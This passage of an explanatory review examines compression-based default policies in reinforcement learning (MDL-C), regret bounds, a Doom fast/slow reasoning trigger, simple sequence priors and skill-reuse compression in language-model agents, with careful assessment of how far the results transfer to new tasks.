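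To calculate C, the proposal still needs an estimate of how much error even a perfect predictor would make, and Yang and colleagues suggest extrapolating this from models of increasing size. If C is really 0.1 and the estimate is wrong by 0.05, the charge is wrong by half. The objective also counts time during training, not the time a user later spends waiting. So far it is untested as a way to balance fast and slow thinking, because the paper's one experiment fixed every thought at 128 tokens.

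### Triggers that people design

The maths models choose a mode after reading the question but before trying to solve it. A designed trigger can use other evidence. DART, for instance, treats agreement among quick drafts as a sign that a question is easy.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested a designed trigger for slower reasoning in the video game Doom, which doesn't pause while a player thinks. A small, fast model, the actor, chooses a command every half second. A slower reasoning model takes over only if the actor has had low confidence three times in a row or shows signs of making no progress. These signs include standing almost still, repeating one command, failing to carry out commands and reaching no new part of the map. The actor keeps playing while the slower model thinks. An actor that confidently repeats an outdated habit would not set off the confidence test, but it could still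 set off one of the others.

Bailo first tested confidence alone, on 600 saved decisions with no time limit. The actor matched a rule-based expert's choice on 56% of them, and the reasoner matched it on 69%. Passing the 30% of decisions the actor was least confident about to the reasoner raised agreement with the expert to 75%, whereas passing a random 30% would have raised it to about 60%.

But the confidence signal was partly superficial. It was high in fights, which the actor handled well, and low when the right move was to collect an item or leave. Within each kind of situation, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The order of the options also mattered, because the first one listed was correct 41% of the time. When Bailo shuffled them, the advantage over random selection fell from 15 points to 7. Accurate actors also did not make the best triggers. The most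 accurate untrained actor gained nothing from handing off its least confident decisions, because its confidence was too weakly related to its mistakes.

No agent reached the exit in any of the 33 live games. With the full gate and a commitment to finish each plan, the main actor covered as much of the map with the reasoner as it did when the same gate issued the fixed command "explore". It opened more doors with the fixed command, but died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 with the reasoner. With only three games for each version, the difference in deaths could be due to chance. Another actor stood still for whole games on its own, but moved when given either the reasoner or the fixed command.

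A well-timed trigger was therefore not enough, because the reasoning that followed was often no better than a fixed rule. When a closed door stopped a plan, the reasoner usually concluded that it needed a key, although the doors on that route opened without one. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, but the game description didn't show which ones. The plans were also late. By the time one took effect, the game information it was based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old.

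## How far does the learned division carry over to new tasks?

A new task can differ from an old one in its goal (a driver has to reach an unfamiliar address), its rules (a road sign now means the opposite) or its whole domain (the driver has to sail a boat). A result may also fail to carry over to a larger agent, even on the same tasks. MDL-C has been tested on new goals and on one reversed rule, in small simulated worlds. Nobody appears to have trained a default policy in one domain and reused it in another, and the evidence on larger agents comes from related methods.

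### Why a short summary should carry over

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. Because there are so few short rules, one that fits a lot of experience is unlikely to fit it by luck. For example, a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 0.9^100 chance, or about 0.00003, of fitting 100 independent cases perfectly. There are at most 1,024 rules of up to 10 bits, so the chance that any rule this bad fits all 100 cases is below 3%. There could be over a million rules of up to 20 bits, and about 28 bad ones might fit all 100 cases.

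*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves the related result that a trained model's description length limits how far its errors on test examples can exceed those on training examples. Such arguments rely on the new cases coming from the same source as the old ones, so a short rule can fail as badly as a long one if the source changes.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Moskovitz and colleagues prove something similar for default policies. Let ℓₖ be the average KL divergence between the best policy for task k and the default policy that the agent had before meeting that task. Let ℓ̄ₖ be the same quantity for the best single default policy, chosen with hindsight after all K tasks. The difference is the agent's regret, and on average

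$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\ell_k - \bar{\ell}_k\big) \;\le\; \frac{(C+1)\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where C is the complexity of the hindsight policy in nats and ε is the lowest probability that the default policy ever gives to a best action. Four times as many tasks therefore halve the bound. A more complex hindsight policy raises it, so the agent needs more tasks to learn a complicated summary than a simple one.

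The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The world draws tasks independently from one fixed distribution.
- Every task has a single best policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, and the control policy finds it.
- The default policy never gives a best action less than probability ε.
- The complexity penalty can fall to zero if the default policy's weights become noisy enough.

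A second result, that the control policy learns faster as the default policy's regret falls, also requires a finite number of situations and actions.

The bound is loose for small numbers of tasks. Since the default policy always gives the best action a probability of at least ε, its average regret can't exceed ln(1/ε). The bound improves on this only when the number of tasks, K, is greater than (C + 1)². That is more than 121 tasks if C is 10 nats and more than 10,201 if C is 100. The experiments that presented tasks in sequence used three or four. The theorem gives almost no information about so few tasks, so the evidence there has to come from the experiments alone.

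Low regret also doesn't make a default policy useful. If half the tasks call for a left turn and half for a right turn in the same situation, and the default policy can't tell them apart, the best it can do is give each turn a probability of 0.5. An agent that learns this default policy has no regret, even though the policy doesn't help it choose which way to turn.

### New goals and a reversed cue

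In the grid of four connected rooms, Moskovitz and colleagues first placed goals only in the top left and bottom right rooms, and then only in the other two. Each phase lasted 20,000 episodes, and the limit on each episode fell from 100 steps in the first phase to 25 in the second. Only the default policy carried over to the second phase.

Another experiment reversed the meaning of a cue partway through training. The goal was always in the top left or bottom right corner, and for the first 8,000 episodes the cue indicated which corner held the goal. For the next 8,000 episodes, it indicated the other corner.

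The table gives the total reward, in thousands, that each agent lost in the second phase compared with an ideal agent, with standard errors. These totals are averaged over eight runs, while the learning curves are averaged over ten.

| Agent | New goals | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| No learned default policy | 125 ± 18 | 88 ± 16 |
| No default policy, but a compressed control policy | 148 ± 19 | 82 ± 20 |
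| Uncompressed default policy | 177 ± 11 | 104 ± 22 |
| Default policy with the goal hidden by hand | 123 ± 25 | 77 ± 29 |
| MDL-C | 108 ± 24 | 51 ± 17 |

The clearest difference is between MDL-C and the agent with an uncompressed default policy, which did worse on new goals than an agent that started from scratch. Without compression, nothing pushes the default policy to ignore the goal, so it copies the control policy. When the goals move to other rooms, it has learned directions only for the old ones. When the cue reverses, it always favours the wrong corner. The new control policy is then penalised for departing from this misleading default. MDL-C's default policy ignores the goal, so it can still guide the agent to a door without favouring a particular destination.

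MDL-C's advantage over starting afresh is less certain. For new goals the gap is 17,000, which is smaller than the standard error of either total, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap for the reversed cue is more than twice as large, but with only eight runs it is still just suggestive. The compressed control policy did no better than an ordinary one on new goals, so simplifying the policy that acts is apparently no substitute for keeping a separate summary.

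According to the researchers, hiding the goal by hand worked about as well as MDL-C here because the designer knew which input would change. Knowing this solves most of the problem in the reversed-cue experiment, since a default policy that can't see the cue can't learn the wrong meaning for it.

In a later navigation test, Moskovitz and colleagues also found that MDL-C found the shortest path to a new goal in fewer trials than an agent with the same architecture but no compression.

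### One body, several tasks

In one set of experiments, MDL-C controlled two simulated bodies, a walker and a cartpole (a cart that has to balance a pole), and learned each body's tasks one after another. Both come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The walker had to stand, walk and run. The cart had to keep the pole upright or swing it up from hanging down, with either frequent or rare rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues report that, averaged over eight runs, MDL-C learned each body's hardest task faster when it had already trained on more of the others.

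The uncompressed default policy again copied the latest task. When the agent had just learned to swing the pole up with frequent rewards, it did very well on the version with rare rewards, because the same movements solve both. After practice at keeping the pole upright, it never learned to swing it up. Copying works very well when the next task is like the last one, but an average over these task orders obscures this.

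Other experiments mixed the tasks from the start. MDL-C lost about 10% less reward than an ordinary agent on the walker and 6% less on the cartpole. These gaps are large compared with the standard errors, so they are the most reliable numerical results for MDL-C. But the agents were tested on the same tasks they trained on, so the results show faster learning across a known set of tasks, not transfer to a new one. No agent in this mixed training learned to swing up the pole when rewards were rare.

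On the walker, hiding the task's label by hand gave no advantage over an ordinary agent. Standing, walking and running require different speeds, so the walker's velocity can reveal much of what the label would. MDL-C's default policy partly learned to ignore velocity, which a designer might not think to hide.

### A Stroop test without practice

All these agents retrained on the new task, whereas people can often follow a new instruction at once. Most people, for example, have never practised naming the ink colour of a conflicting colour word before their first Stroop test. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore trained an agent on colours without words and on words without colours, and then showed it words in conflicting ink for the first time. The agent used the task cue to answer correctly on the vast majority of trials, and did significantly better than a network without compression. It also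 showed the usual Stroop interference.

The researchers then removed the word from the conflicting stimuli and measured how much the agent's response probabilities changed. The probabilities changed less for MDL-C than for the uncompressed network, so the irrelevant word had less influence on MDL-C.

A preference for simple rules doesn't by itself explain this success. During training, the agent saw either a word or a colour, never both, so it could have ignored the cue and named whatever was there. That rule is simple and fits the training data perfectly, but it fails when the word and the ink conflict. The test is also a limited form of generalisation, because the cues, words, colours and answers were all familiar and only their combination was new.

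### Agents that prefer simple sequences

Compression can also act on the order of an agent's actions. Walking repeats the same few movements, so a record of a walker's actions takes fewer bits than a record of random ones. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, rewarded agents for producing sequences that compress well. In one version, a network φ learns to predict each action from the previous ones, and the agent's reward becomes

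$$r - \alpha\,\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \log \varphi(a_t|a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\big],$$

where α is the weight on simplicity. The network works like a default policy that can see only what the agent has just done. Another version replaces it with LZ4, an ordinary program for compressing files, and charges the agent for the extra length that each action adds to the compressed record.

On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs each, the LZ4 agent learned faster than the standard methods on most tasks and was never clearly worse than the ordinary agent it was based on. Compression itself seems to be responsible, because the advantage disappeared when the actions given to LZ4 were rounded so coarsely that they all looked simple or so finely that none did. The agent with a learned predictor earned about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent on several walking and running tasks,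 but it earned the most reward per bit of information on five of the eight tasks.

Saanum and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to what the agents observed. The LZ4 agent earned the most reward at every noise level, but overall it kept only 20% of its noise-free performance, compared with 17% for the ordinary agent. Some agents with simpler policies kept a larger share, but they had earned less without noise.

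In another test, the agents acted normally for 15 steps and then had to continue without seeing anything, using only which action usually comes next. On running tasks, even LZ4 did much better than choosing actions without regard to order. This suggests that a simple routine can continue for a while without observation, as a habit does.

The method also helped with three robot-arm tasks that involve less repetition, and with control from images. The researchers trained a separate agent for each task, so these results show that a preference for simplicity is useful in several domains, but not that an agent can carry a habit from one domain to another. In another experiment, they trained the predictor on successful behaviour from all eight tasks and then gave it to new agents, which learned faster. This did not test transfer to a new task, because the predictor's training had included the task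 that each new agent had to learn.

### Larger agents and more recent tests

No independent replication of MDL-C's transfer experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest test on larger agents is *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to act in text-based worlds. The method labels each action as a skill, such as "explore" or "take", and builds a dictionary of sequences that often occur in successful attempts. Each successful attempt is then penalized in proportion to the number of dictionary entries needed to describe it. If "explore, take, heat, deliver" is one entry, those four steps are penalized the same as a single unusual step.

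| Training | Household tasks outside the training distribution | Cooking | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Penalty for each step | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| Penalty for description length | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

The household result is the most relevant to transfer, but most of the gain came from discouraging extra steps. The description-length penalty beat the plain penalty by 2 scenes out of 134. The two penalties differed much more in cooking. When an ingredient was already cooked, models trained to save steps often followed the recipe literally, cooked it again and burned it. This caused 74% of their failures, compared with 21% for models rewarded only for success.

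A summary of past successes could also hurt performance. Xu and colleagues built the dictionary from a store of successful attempts, but easy recipes dominated the store. Without it, the share of hard recipes the model solved rose from 9.0% to 18.5%, while the share of easy ones stayed at 99.8%. But removing the store lowered success on the household tasks and puzzles.

These experiments support the idea that compressible behaviour generalises better, but they don't test the division between two processes, because each model has a single policy. The dictionary also depends on a list of skills that people wrote for each world, so a new domain would need a new list.

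Work on pruning, which removes connections from a network during training, gives mixed results. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained agents on several grid-world tasks at once. On a set of five tasks, gradual pruning raised the normalised score from 0.65 to 0.81 for an ordinary shared network, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 for a design that already kept its tasks' representations apart. A second pruning method lowered that design's score to 0.78. Todorov and colleagues link the gains to keeping more of the network's units active and able to learn, which is different from having a summary that suits new tasks. Their scores also come from the tasks the agents trained on.

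*From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that larger networks do not need much longer summaries. If they did, the case for compression would weaken as agents grew. The researchers replaced the weights of control networks with a description up to 100,000 times smaller that could still produce most of the same behaviours. They adapted agents to particular tasks by searching among these short descriptions. They conjecture that the length needed depends on the complexity of the environment, not on the size of the network.

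### When the old habits are wrong

A default policy should hurt performance when it almost never takes the action that is best in a new task. Suppose turning left was the best action in every earlier task, but now a right turn earns 1 point and a left turn earns nothing. The table shows how often an agent turns right after it has learned these rewards, if it balances reward against a penalty of λ points per nat for departing from its default policy.

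| Default probability of turning right | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |

An agent that has not yet discovered the reward is worse off. If it follows a default policy that turns right 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average to turn right once. If the reward requires three right turns in a row, it needs a million. This is probably why practice at holding the pole upright was so harmful.

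The theory gives a simple threshold for harm. Moskovitz and colleagues take from Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, a bound on learning time that contains the factor

$$\kappa = \frac{2nq}{2nq-1},$$

where n is the number of actions and q is the probability that the default policy gives to the best one. With four actions, κ is 1.14 for a perfect default policy and 2 for one that chooses at random. It reaches 6 when q is 15% and grows without limit as q approaches 12.5%. A default policy therefore helps if it does better than random guessing, but in this bound the possible harm is much greater than the possible benefit. The bound averages κ over situations, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh a lot of good advice.

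Compression limits the harm where earlier tasks disagreed with one another. The default policy is close to random in the doorways of the four rooms, for example, so it interferes little with a new goal. Compression doesn't limit the harm where every earlier task agreed, because a rule with no exceptions is the easiest kind to describe, and a compressed default policy will assign very high probability to the actions that follow it.

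Recovery can be slow too, because the version of MDL-C for sequences of tasks keeps a record of everything it has learned. After 100 tasks that called for a left turn, a default policy that can't tell old tasks from new ones needs 100 that call for a right turn before it gives left and right equal probability. An agent that gave less weight to old tasks would recover sooner but lose useful habits if the change proved temporary.

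Agents that use websites face the same problem when a site changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes an objective that penalises the agent for departing from a prior, which may come from a language model, human knowledge or workflows learned earlier. If a redesign moves a button, the penalty pushes the agent towards the old workflow just when it needs to explore.
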